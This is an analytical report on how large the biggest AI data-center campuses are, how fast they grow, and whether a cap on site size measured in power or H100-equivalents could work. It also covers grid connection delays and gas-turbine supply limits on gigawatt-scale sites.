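# How large the biggest AI sites may become by 2030, and what delay would cost a cap on their size

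## What is an AI site, how is its size measured, and what would a cap limit?

An AI site, or campus, is one or more neighbouring buildings containing AI chips that a single company owns or operates. AI developers use them to train new models and to run finished models for customers. The largest known site in late November 2026 is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates site sizes from satellite images, permits and company documents, puts it at 1,246 megawatts (MW), or about 1.25 gigawatts (GW). A million American homes draw roughly one gigawatt, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

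Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Some people who worry about where AI is heading would like governments to agree on a limit, which could take the form of a facility cap, an upper limit on the power or the computing capacity of any single AI site. The choice of unit matters a great deal, because some existing sites would exceed a limit in one unit but fall well below a similar-looking limit in the other.

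### What stands on a gigawatt campus

Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, is a good example of an AI site. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) describes three buildings on 315 acres, with 1.2 million square feet under their roofs. A separate data center holds ordinary processors and storage systems, which are five football fields long. Hot water from the machines runs out to the sides of the buildings, where 172 twenty-foot fans cool it before it returns. Most campuses also have an electrical substation and rows of diesel generators for backup. Colossus 2 also has batteries, and gas turbines just over the state line in Mississippi, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists among the site's construction stages.

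The chips are mounted in racks, cabinets a little over two metres tall. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a rack in a data center that does no AI work, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips. Each rack at Fairwater draws about 140 kilowatts, so a gigawatt would power about 7,000 of them, or about half a million chips.

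Developers put half a million chips in one place mostly to train models. In training, a model predicts the next small piece of text or image, compares its prediction with the right answer and adjusts itself, trillions of times. Developers spread this work over many thousands of chips, which have to keep exchanging results, so a slow network leaves expensive chips idle. Distance slows the exchange, and Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) names the speed of light as a key bottleneck. Chips exchange data at 1.8 terabytes a second inside a rack, but the links between racks run at 800 gigabits (0.1 terabytes) a second, eighteen times less. Microsoft built its halls in two storeys to shorten the cables, which can run up and down as well as sideways.

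Running a finished model for customers creates much less pressure of this kind. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about a twentieth of a second to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model may need ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. Even for training, companies can give up some closeness in return for other advantages. Microsoft has laid long-distance fibre between its campuses because, it says, the largest training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single campus.

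### Gigawatts of what?

Power is the usual measure of a site's size, but there are several kinds of it. IT power is the electrical capacity available to chips, servers, storage and network equipment, without cooling. Facility power is IT power plus cooling, lighting and other overhead, and Epoch AI puts it 20 to 50 percent higher. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is simple:

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

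Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's facility power to its IT power. Unless it has better evidence about a site, Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else. Epoch AI recorded 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, when two of its buildings were running, a ratio of 1.4.

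Companies don't always make clear which kind of power they mean. In a stock-market filing, SpaceX listed the first cluster of chips at Colossus 2 at about 210 MW of "compute power", which Epoch AI interprets as the power of the AI servers alone. On that reading, adding 14 percent for the rest of the computing equipment gives 239 MW of IT power, and multiplying that by the default 1.4 gives about 335 MW of facility power. Two sites that are both announced as "one gigawatt" could therefore differ in size by 60 percent. IT power is the better basis for comparison because it leaves out differences in climate and cooling, so figures in megawatts or gigawatts in this report refer to IT power unless labelled as facility power.

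All of these are capacities. Average consumption is lower, typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because chips are sometimes idle and need maintenance. A cap on capacity would therefore be a different rule from a cap on electricity consumed.

The published figures are also estimates. Where Epoch AI knows the number and type of chips, it calculates the IT power from those. More often it counts the cooling units outside the buildings, multiplies by the capacity of each, and divides by an allowance for heat from other equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the result is within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time. For Colossus 2, that means a range of 890 to 1,740 MW. New Carlisle, the second-largest site, has no outdoor cooling units to count. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) instead bases its estimate of 1,037 MW on satellite images, regulatory filings,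 the efficiency of the chips and other people's reports, and the true figure could easily be above or below one gigawatt.

Computing capacity needs its own unit because chips differ too much in performance for a count of them to be a useful measure. Amazon owns the chips at the New Carlisle site in Indiana, and the AI developer Anthropic uses them. The site's first seven buildings held almost 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, according to Epoch AI. The first cluster at Colossus 2 had nearly the same computing capacity with about 110,000 Nvidia chips.

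The common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance. Epoch AI adds up the peak speed of all the chips at a site and divides by the speed of one H100, which is 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Both speeds count operations on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in training. New Carlisle now has a peak speed of 1.62 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, or about 818,000 H100e.

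This figure is less reliable than the one for power. It is a theoretical peak, which real work does not reach. At most sites, nobody outside the company has seen the chips, so Epoch AI infers their type from what the owner had recently acquired and their number from the estimated power. Any error in the power estimate carries over, and the guess about chip type adds another source of error.

### Operating, under construction, announced

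New Carlisle also shows why one site can have two or three sizes. Eighteen buildings are operating and total 1,037 MW. Fourteen more are under construction, and Epoch AI expects them to bring the total to 1,925 MW in early 2028. The evidence that the newest of the eighteen are operating is a rule of thumb about how long Amazon takes to start up a building after the roof is on. The forecast for the next fourteen is based on an air-quality permit, visible foundations, and the pace of the earlier buildings.

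Forecast completion dates like these can slip. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be complete in September 2027. By November 2026, its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put completion in the second quarter of 2028. Still, Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely.

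Announced capacity is much less reliable. Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centers, indicates in *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) that 51 percent of the giant projects companies proposed between 2021 and 2024 will either shrink or never be built. A negotiator who based a cap on press releases would badly overestimate how much capacity there was to limit.

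### A cap in watts and a cap in computing capacity

Dividing a site's computing capacity by its power gives its capacity per gigawatt. Colossus 2, in Memphis, has 1.475 million H100e on 1.246 GW, or about 1.2 million H100e per gigawatt. New Carlisle, in Indiana, has 818,000 on 1.037 GW, or about 0.8 million per gigawatt. Colossus 2 gets about 50% more computing from each gigawatt because the two sites use different chips.

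Now suppose that governments had agreed on a round number. The late-November figures from Epoch AI for the three sites nearest to the line give this result:

| Site | IT power | Computing capacity | H100e per GW | Over a 1 GW cap? | Over a 1 million H100e cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 H100e | 1.18 million | Yes | Yes |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | 0.79 million | Yes | No |
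| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | 1.24 million | No | Yes |

Each cap puts a different pair of sites over the limit. Amazon would have reason to prefer the cap measured in computing capacity, and Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, would have reason to prefer the one measured in watts. If the one-gigawatt limit applied to facility power, Abilene would probably exceed that limit too, since 824 MW times 1.4 is about 1,150 MW.

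A cap on power and a cap on computing capacity also diverge over time, because newer chips do more work per watt. Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has 199,000 H100e on 237 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) projects 904,000 H100e on 395 MW for 2028. Power would rise by two thirds, while computing capacity would grow to four and a half times its present level. This is probably an extreme case, since Omaha's present stock includes some fairly old chips. But at the projected ratio, a site just under a 1 GW cap could hold about 2.3 million H100e, about 50% more than Colossus 2 holds today. A fixed cap in watts therefore allows more computing capacity every year. Under a cap of 1 million H100e, computing capacity would stay limited to the same level, and the power a site could use would fall as chips improved, from about 845 MW with the chips of Colossus 2 to about 440 MW at Omaha's projected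 ratio.

However, a site's power is far easier to check than its computing capacity. Outsiders can estimate the power of most large sites from the cooling equipment, but a company can replace old chips with better ones without changing the outside of the building much. To enforce a cap on computing capacity, inspectors would need reliable records of the chips or access to the building.

### Why anyone would limit size, and why others think it is the wrong target

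One argument for a facility cap is that large sites are the easiest part of AI development to see and count. Ideas spread through conversation, and a finished model is a file that somebody can copy. But a gigawatt campus takes thousands of people years to build, and satellite images show its buildings and usually its cooling equipment. Only two of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have more than a gigawatt of IT power.

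*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to prevent the development of AI much smarter than humans. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards such AI as a likely cause of human extinction. The paper argues from similar facts that verification is practical, because AI chips are expensive and specialised, frontier developers need thousands of them, and few companies make them. The draft treaty limits the total number of operations in a training run. It does not limit the size of sites, but it would require any concentration of more than 16 H100e to be in a monitored facility. A cap on facility size would be a small further step, since it would also rely on large numbers of chips being hard to hide.

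AI sites are easy to count, but existing counts are incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers about 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range from 30 to 78 percent. The rest is probably largely at smaller sites, which a cap on the largest would not affect. Enforcing the cap would still require finding every large site, including those in countries that publish few permits.

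The main objection to a cap is that size is a poor proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues themselves write that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and that better algorithms and data are rapidly increasing the capability a given amount of computing can produce. A cap that looked strict when governments signed it might, some years later, allow the systems it was meant to prevent. They propose restricting research into better algorithms as well, which is much more intrusive than limiting buildings.

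The draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Colossus 2, with its chips at half their peak speed, would pass that threshold in about eleven minutes. A 20 MW site with the same kind of chips, one sixtieth of the size, would need about twelve hours. A facility cap around a gigawatt therefore could not replace that threshold. It could restrain only the largest runs on a single site, and an owner could partly get around that by training for longer.

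The owner of a large site can divide it among many jobs, including answering customers' questions, instead of using it all for one large training run. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a programming tool, share Colossus 2. A facility cap would apply equally to a campus that trains the world's most advanced model and one that only serves users. It would also let a company build ten sites just under the limit.

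These weaknesses are serious if a cap is the only rule, but less so if governments adopt it as a first step because they can check it, and add other rules later. The second version of the proposal is more plausible.

A cap on the size of AI sites remains a proposal. In the United States, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has introduced a bill to halt construction and expansion of AI data centers, including all those above 20 MW, until Congress passes new laws on AI, but it is unlikely to pass, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The bill would apply only within the United States. There is no public sign that governments are negotiating over the size of sites, even after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in November 2026. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced afterwards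 that the two had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details. The only concrete element his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described was that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. At the briefing where he announced the guardrails, Trump also said he would keep pushing for more data centers in the United States.

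## How large are the biggest sites now, and how fast has the record grown?

In August 2024 the largest known AI site was a Google campus in Papillion, Nebraska, with 237 MW of IT power. Colossus 2, the record site at the end of November 2026, has more than five times as much. In a September 2026 study, Epoch AI examined 308 dated construction steps at 86 sites and found six since mid-2024 that set a new size record. The last two rows of the table come from Epoch AI's later updates.

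| Date | Record site | Owner | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion, Nebraska | Google | 237 MW |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 278 MW |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 910 MW |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 MW |
| October 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW |
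| Late November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW |

The record grows in jumps because companies switch on one or more buildings at a time. SpaceXAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 239 MW by October 2025, 490 MW by April 2026 and 946 MW by June 2026.

Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, with 676 MW, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, with 636 MW, are the next largest after the two leaders and Stargate Abilene. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks total 15.7 GW, so Colossus 2 makes up about 8 percent.

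### Two leaders in one month

In its ranking of 6 November 2026, Epoch AI listed New Carlisle as the largest AI site, with 1,037 MW, and Colossus 2 as the second largest, with 946 MW. Its overview page still had them in that order on 27 November. By 30 November, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 by 300 MW and moved the site to first place.

The revision probably doesn't mean SpaceXAI switched on 300 MW in three days. Epoch AI's August forecast had the site reaching 1,531 MW in February 2027, when a third building would be ready, and 300 MW is about half of that increase. SpaceXAI may have started up part of the expansion early. It's also possible that the equipment had been running for some time before the estimate included it.

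New Carlisle's lead was also partly a forecast. The step from 910 to 1,037 MW depends on two buildings whose generators and cooling were still under construction in June, when the latest high-resolution satellite image that Epoch AI lists was taken. Epoch AI applied its rule of thumb about finished roofs and added four months for the unfinished equipment. This gave 19 October, the day the site's figure went up according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). If Amazon was running late, Colossus 2 has held the record continuously since June.

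Colossus 2 already had the most computing capacity, so the leader by that measure did not change in November. This is why a report listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* could call Colossus 2 the world's largest on the same day that New Carlisle ranked first by power. The report was about a Huawei site in China with 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

The ranking also depends on where one site ends and the next begins. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that neighbouring buildings in a site are less than 10 km apart. *Data Centers 2026*, by Data Center Richness, describes a different ranking by the research firm SemiAnalysis, with two groups of Google campuses at the top, one around Omaha (including Council Bluffs, Iowa) and one around Columbus, Ohio. SemiAnalysis estimates that the Columbus group has more than a gigawatt of computing equipment but that only about 500 MW of it is for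 AI, so the group would rank below both Colossus 2 and New Carlisle on AI power alone. A facility cap would need a definition of a site that settles such cases.

### How good are the estimates?

The 946 MW figure for Colossus 2 is among the better estimates. In its stock-market filing, SpaceX lists a first cluster of about 210 MW, a second of 220 MW and a further expansion of at least 400 MW. These add up to 830 MW for the AI servers, and adding the standard 14 percent for other computing equipment gives 946 MW. Epoch AI checked this figure against the equipment on site. The cooling equipment could support about 850 MW and the power equipment about 900 MW, both slightly lower but close enough to suggest that the expansion had happened.

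At most sites Epoch AI has to rely on cooling units and on permits, which often give the number and size of the backup generators. Counting cooling units can work very well. At Google's Omaha site, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, measured their fans and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling water flow given in a permit converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

The method can also fail badly if somebody misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which led to an early estimate of 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Where another figure is available for comparison, the current version's estimates are between 77 and 118 percent of that figure.

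New Carlisle has no cooling units to count, which matters a lot for the trend because the site supplies three of the six records in the September study. Its power works out to about 57 MW per building at all three dates, so an error in that figure would shift all three records together. The best check is an October 2025 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana, which fits the seven buildings then in use.

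### Fitting a growth rate to six records

Epoch AI's method for turning the records into a growth rate is a log-linear fit. It takes the logarithm of each power figure, plots it against the date and finds the straight line that passes closest to the points. A straight line on this scale means that power is multiplied by the same factor every year. For the six records up to June 2026, the factor is 2.3, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.9 to 2.7. The doubling time follows from the factor:

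doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln 2.3 ≈ 10

With the interval included, the record doubles every 8 to 13 months.

The growth estimate rests on only six points. Two of them are New Carlisle breaking its own record, so they mainly reflect how fast one company filled one site with copies of the same building. If those buildings had 41 MW each instead of 57, which is at the edge of the usual error, the same calculation would give growth of about 2.1 times a year.

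The September study tests the effect of such errors more generally. Besides the usual error in power, Epoch AI expects about one date in five to be off by more than six months. It ran 10,000 simulations in which it shifted the six dates and power figures at random and fitted the line again. The middle 90 percent of the resulting growth rates ran from 1.5 to 2.9 times a year. The low end is probably too low, because random errors in the dates spread the points sideways and flatten the line. For that reason, Epoch AI keeps 2.3 as its central estimate and doesn't treat the simulated range as a formal confidence interval.

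A large site could also have gone unnoticed, particularly outside the United States, where Epoch AI's coverage is thinner. It would have to be very large to matter today. On 27 November the largest known site outside the United States was DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Malaysia, with 473 MW.

Adding the two newest records to the calculation lowers the estimated growth rate from 2.3 to about 2.1 times a year. Colossus 2 is 11 percent below the original fitted line, which reaches about 1,400 MW at the end of November 2026. The lower rate is well inside the original interval, so it isn't evidence that growth has changed, but it is a reason to treat 2.3 as uncertain.

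### Computing capacity has grown faster than power

Epoch AI estimated the seven-month doubling time for computing capacity in a separate June 2026 study, applying the same kind of fit to the largest sites by H100e. The record rose from about 80,000 H100e at Papillion in August 2024 to about 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus site in May 2026, and the fitted growth rate is 3.3 times a year. Google, SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each held the record during that time.

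This estimate also has wide margins. When Epoch AI varied the data at random, the growth rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. The two studies aren't independent evidence, because most of the computing figures depend on power estimates.

Computing capacity at record sites has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year and power by 2.3, which implies that computing per watt has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Power has fallen slightly below its trend, but computing capacity has kept up. The June trend gives about 1.45 million H100e for the end of November 2026, and Colossus 2 has 1.475 million. A government that tracked only power might conclude that the build-up was slowing, even though computing capacity at the largest site was still growing as fast as before.

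### The sites due by mid-2028

The September study also lists the sites that would set new records up to May 2028, based on construction already under way. The first was New Carlisle's October expansion. The table compares the power of each of the other four with the 2.3-times trend for the same date.

| Expected date | Site | Expected IT power | Power on the trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | about 1,700 MW |
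| January 2028 | Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 1,676 MW | about 3,400 MW |
| March 2028 | New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | about 4,100 MW |
| May 2028 | Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | about 4,600 MW |

Colossus 2 would stay fairly close to the trend in early 2027. There would then be no new record for ten months, and the three sites due in 2028 would have about half the power that the trend predicts. If the trend still held, records that low would occur less than 3 percent of the time. The 90 percent prediction interval for mid-May 2028 is about 2.6 to 8.1 GW, and Fairwater would fall below it.

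Epoch AI also fitted a line with a bend in it to all eleven points, measured and projected. The best fit puts the bend exactly where the projections begin. The record grows 2.3 times a year before the bend and only 1.5 times a year after it, a rate that doubles it about every 20 months. The bent line scores 6.8 points better than a straight one on the Bayesian information criterion, a standard statistical score that penalises extra complexity. That would normally be fairly strong support, but five of the eleven points are forecasts. In the newest figures, growth from 1,246 MW now to 2,263 MW in May 2028 would also be 1.5 times a year.

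One reason to doubt the slowdown is that Epoch AI includes a planned site only after construction has begun, so a forecast made in 2026 could miss a site that a company starts next year. Such omissions can't explain much of the slowdown before May 2028, though. Epoch AI expects New Carlisle's next fourteen buildings to take 22 months from visible foundations to operation. At that pace, a site whose foundations appeared today would open in the autumn of 2028. SpaceXAI builds faster. It took Colossus 2 from land clearing to 946 MW in under 16 months, so it could still open a site sooner that the forecast doesn't include.

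Completion dates matter more than missing sites. A year ago, Fairwater was expected to be completed in September 2027. A 2,263 MW campus opening then would have been only about 15 percent below the trend. Much of Fairwater's shortfall therefore comes from the further eight-month wait, during which the trend keeps rising. Delays are also more common than early finishes, so the actual records in 2028 could be lower than forecast.

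The forecasts have changed since September. Epoch AI's ranking of 6 November lists Hyperion at 1,632 MW. It also includes OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico, at 1,750 MW, some time in 2028. The New Mexico site would set a record only if it opened before New Carlisle's expansion to 1,925 MW. The outlook for computing capacity has also weakened. In June, Epoch AI expected the computing record to return to its trend around the start of 2028, because of Hyperion and a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. On 30 October it cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million H100e to 2.3 million.

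Some of these forecasts turn out well. In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100e, which is 5 percent below Epoch AI's present estimate. It seems more likely than not that the power record will grow more slowly up to mid-2028. Epoch AI is more cautious and considers the projected points weak evidence at most.

### Growth since 2019

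*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. For those that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they started up, the electrical power needed grew by a factor of 2.0 a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.6 to 2.2. Their peak performance on 16-bit numbers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, half of it from using more chips and half from better chips.

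The two power trends are measured slightly differently. Pilz and colleagues include cooling, which Epoch AI leaves out, and they fit a line to 57 leading systems instead of the record holders alone. Their dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the computing capacity that existed. The two trends' intervals still overlap, so growth may have sped up after mid-2024 or stayed at roughly a doubling every year throughout.

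In that dataset, the record grew more slowly than the top ten as a group. Summit, a US government supercomputer at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, needed 13 MW in January 2019, and Colossus 1 needed about 300 MW in March 2025, which is growth of about 1.7 times a year over six years. If the record's growth does slow to 1.5 times a year by 2028, it will be only a little slower than it was before the recent boom.

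## Can enough power reach one site?

With 20 percent overhead, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin will need about 2.7 GW of facility power at its planned size, and a campus with 5 GW of IT power would need 6 GW. Bye's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* compares 5 GW with the average demand of New York City.

The United States generates far more electricity than that. The hard part is getting it to one place within a few years. An owner can connect the site to the grid, build a power plant next to it, or do both, but grid connections and large turbines both have long queues.

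### How a site gets a grid connection

The owner first asks the local utility for a certain number of megawatts by a certain date, and usually pays a deposit. In much of the country a regional grid operator, which coordinates the power plants and high-voltage lines of many utilities, also has to approve the plan. Developers often request power in several places for the same project, so many of the requests in the queue will never lead to a building.

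Engineers then study how the new load would affect the grid. They simulate days of very high demand with the site at full power, remove one line or power plant at a time from the simulation, and note which equipment overloads. If another large project drops out or shrinks, they may have to repeat the study.

The study produces a list of upgrades, which can range from a new substation to a new high-voltage line. Quartz (2026) reports that a large data center takes 18 to 36 months to build, while planning, permitting and completing transmission takes five to ten years. A transmission line crosses many people's land, and according to Bye, holdouts among 1,700 landowners have stalled one between Kansas and Indiana for over a decade.

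Even a site beside an existing line needs transformers to bring the voltage down. Large power transformers take an average of 128 weeks to arrive, or nearly two and a half years, and the type that connects a power plant to the grid takes 144 weeks. Once the equipment is in place, the utility tests it and energizes the site, often in stages, so a campus may run on a few hundred megawatts while the rest of its connection is finished.

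PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for an area from Illinois to North Carolina, wants to shorten the study stage. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) describes PJM's proposal to study large loads and new power plants together in 12 months, about half the present time. But PJM doesn't expect to accept the first applications until late November 2027. The results would come at the end of 2028 or later, and a transformer ordered then, with an average delivery time, would arrive around the middle of 2031. An owner could order earlier but might buy the wrong equipment. In northern Virginia, also in PJM's area, the utility Dominion Energy was already telling developers in 2024 that a connection above 100 MW could take up to seven years.

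The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in the central plains, has an interim service that lets customers connect before upgrades are finished if they accept power cuts when the grid is short of capacity. Customers can use it for up to seven years, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). That limit suggests SPP expects some upgrades to take most of a decade.

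### The federal rules are still proposals

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the terms of interstate transmission. States decide where data centers can be built and what local customers pay. This division has made it hard to write a single rule for large loads.

On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their existing rules on data centers or propose better ones. The orders stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted but put the operators on what Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules on Data Centers*, call a "short leash". Howland (2026) reports in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* that FERC's David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find their own.

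PJM had already tried something stricter. It expects to run short of power from 2027, and it wanted large new users to bring matching generation or have their power cut first in an emergency. In October, FERC rejected most of that plan because it intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). PJM did get its register of large users, which Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* describes as a way to see where big new loads are appearing.

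All six operators have since filed very different proposals. New England's would require large users to bring new supply if they want firm service, meaning power the operator doesn't plan to interrupt. SPP's would share upgrade costs across its region only up to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is lower. Any load above 50 MW reaches the $25 million ceiling, so a gigawatt campus would pay for nearly all of a large upgrade itself.

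PJM would let large users connect sooner if they can reduce their consumption within five minutes of an order. Users would lose the service for 120 days after one failure and permanently after a second. PJM would also let a customer subtract at most 50 MW of on-site generation from its grid use, with some exemptions. Without an exemption, a campus with a 1,000 MW load and a 1,000 MW power plant would count as a 950 MW grid customer.

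PJM has asked for a decision within 120 days, by mid-March 2027. Some observers doubt that the approach will work. Mondaq's *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait* (2026) summarises an article by the economists Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive, who argue that the grid operators are neither independent nor disinterested, and point out that developers already have ways around the queue.

### Generating power on site

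Natural gas is the usual fuel for on-site generation because a gas plant can run day and night and can be built fairly quickly. Bye considers nuclear and solar power as alternatives. New full-size nuclear reactors take more than a decade to build, and perhaps only three closed plants besides Three Mile Island could reopen. Three Mile Island's 835 MW would run a site with about 700 MW of IT power. A solar-powered site with a 5 GW load would need batteries costing more than $5 billion to store ten hours' supply, and would still need another source during long spells of poor weather.

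There are four main ways to turn gas into electricity at a data center:

- A heavy gas turbine burns gas in compressed air and uses the hot exhaust to spin a generator. In a combined-cycle plant, the exhaust then boils water for a steam turbine, which adds about half as much power again from the same fuel.
- An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine adapted to drive a generator. It is small enough to arrive largely assembled, sometimes on trailers, and it starts in minutes.
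- A reciprocating engine has pistons, like a ship's engine. Owners can add such engines a few megawatts at a time.
- A fuel cell makes electricity from gas in a chemical reaction without a flame, so it emits very little of the pollution that complicates air permits.

The table gives rough engineering values. Prices and delivery times are from around the end of 2025, and buyers may well pay more now. The last column shows how many units would produce 6 GW, not counting spares.

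| Type | Output of one unit | Efficiency | Delivery | Cost per kilowatt | Units for 6 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy turbine, combined cycle | 400 MW, or 600 MW with steam | about 60% | 5 years or more | $2,000–2,500 | 10 |
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–50 MW | about 40% | 1.5–3 years | $1,500–2,000 | 120–200 |
| Reciprocating engine | 3–20 MW | 42–50% | 1–2 years | $1,500–2,000 | 300–2,000 |
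| Fuel cell | about 0.3 MW | 50–60% | under a year for small orders | $3,000–4,000 | about 20,000 |

Waiting for combined-cycle turbines would save a company money on fuel, since they burn a third less than aeroderivative ones for the same electricity. At a gas price of $4 per million British thermal units, the usual American unit of heat, fuel for a gigawatt running all year costs about $200 million with combined-cycle turbines at 60 percent efficiency and $300 million with aeroderivative ones at 40 percent.

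But waiting is far more expensive than fuel. Bye puts the cost of a 1 GW data center at about $30 billion, including $20 billion for chips, and cites an Epoch AI estimate of $3.5 billion for a gas plant to run it. If the chips lose their value evenly over five years, a year without electricity wastes $4 billion, more than the cost of the gas plant. This is why companies pay for inefficient turbines and, according to Quartz, refurbished jet engines.

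### The turbine makers' order books

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi make most of the world's heavy gas turbines. GE Vernova (2026) said in July that its gas turbine orders and reservations had grown from 100 to 116 GW in a quarter. Jaffe (2026) gives 69 GW for Siemens Energy, after 15 GW of new orders in a quarter, and 35 GW for Mitsubishi's large turbines. The total is 220 GW, but the figures aren't fully comparable because GE Vernova's includes reservations. Customers pay for a reservation to hold a delivery date before they place a firm order.

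GE Vernova's total has kept rising, reaching 122 GW at the end of September (*GE Vernova Aktie*, 2026). Chief executive Scott Strazik expects at least 130 GW by the end of the year (dpa-AFX, *ROUNDUP/KI-Stromhunger*, 2026). In December he forecast at least 150 GW by the end of 2027. About 90 GW of that would be firm orders (Reuters, *GE Vernova prévoit un carnet de commandes dépassant les 250 milliards*, 2026).

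GE Vernova shipped only 3 GW of turbines in the second quarter of 2026, while it signed 20 GW of new orders and reservations. At that pace it would ship 12 GW a year. In 2025 the company announced that it would raise output to about 20 GW a year in the second half of 2026 and 24 GW by 2028. Strazik's latest remarks imply an even higher rate. According to HeadTopics' *GE VERNOVA*, having 150 GW under contract at the end of 2027 would leave the company practically sold out through 2032, which works out to 30 GW a year over those five years. Either GE Vernova plans another expansion or some of those turbines will arrive after 2032.

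The other two are also expanding. Mitsubishi said in 2025 that it aimed to double its capacity within two years. dpa's *4,1 Milliarden Euro* (2026) reports that Siemens Energy plans to keep adding capacity. The company's €164 billion of orders also include grid equipment and wind turbines, so the total is a poor measure of its gas orders alone.

Delivery dates matter more than the totals for how large a site can be in 2030. In July, GE Vernova was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026), and by the autumn it had sold some turbines for 2032. Most of the heavy turbines that will run in 2030 therefore already have a buyer. A developer who isn't in the queue would have to take over somebody else's place, use smaller machines or connect to the grid. A rich company may be able to take over a place, since data centers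 accounted for only about a fifth of GE Vernova's contracted capacity in mid-2026.

### How many turbines does a 5 GW site need?

A site with 5 GW of IT power and 6 GW of facility power would need fifteen 400 MW turbines, all running, if it had no grid connection and no steam turbines. Turbines break down and need maintenance, though. Suppose that each is out of service 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all fifteen are running is then

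0.95<sup>15</sup> ≈ 0.46

so the site would be short of power more than half the time. To find how many spares it needs, add up the probabilities that no more turbines are out than there are spares. With two spares, the plant still falls short 5 percent of the time, or about 440 hours a year. Three spares reduce this to 95 hours and four to 18 hours. Nineteen turbines, with a combined capacity of 7.6 GW, would therefore be a reasonable number. With overhead of 40 percent instead of 20, the site would need about 22.

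Smaller units require more machines but less spare capacity. With 50 MW turbines, 120 would carry the load and about 15 spares would give similar reliability, so the spare capacity would be one eighth of the load instead of one quarter. Both calculations are a bit optimistic, because one fault in the gas supply could stop many turbines at once.

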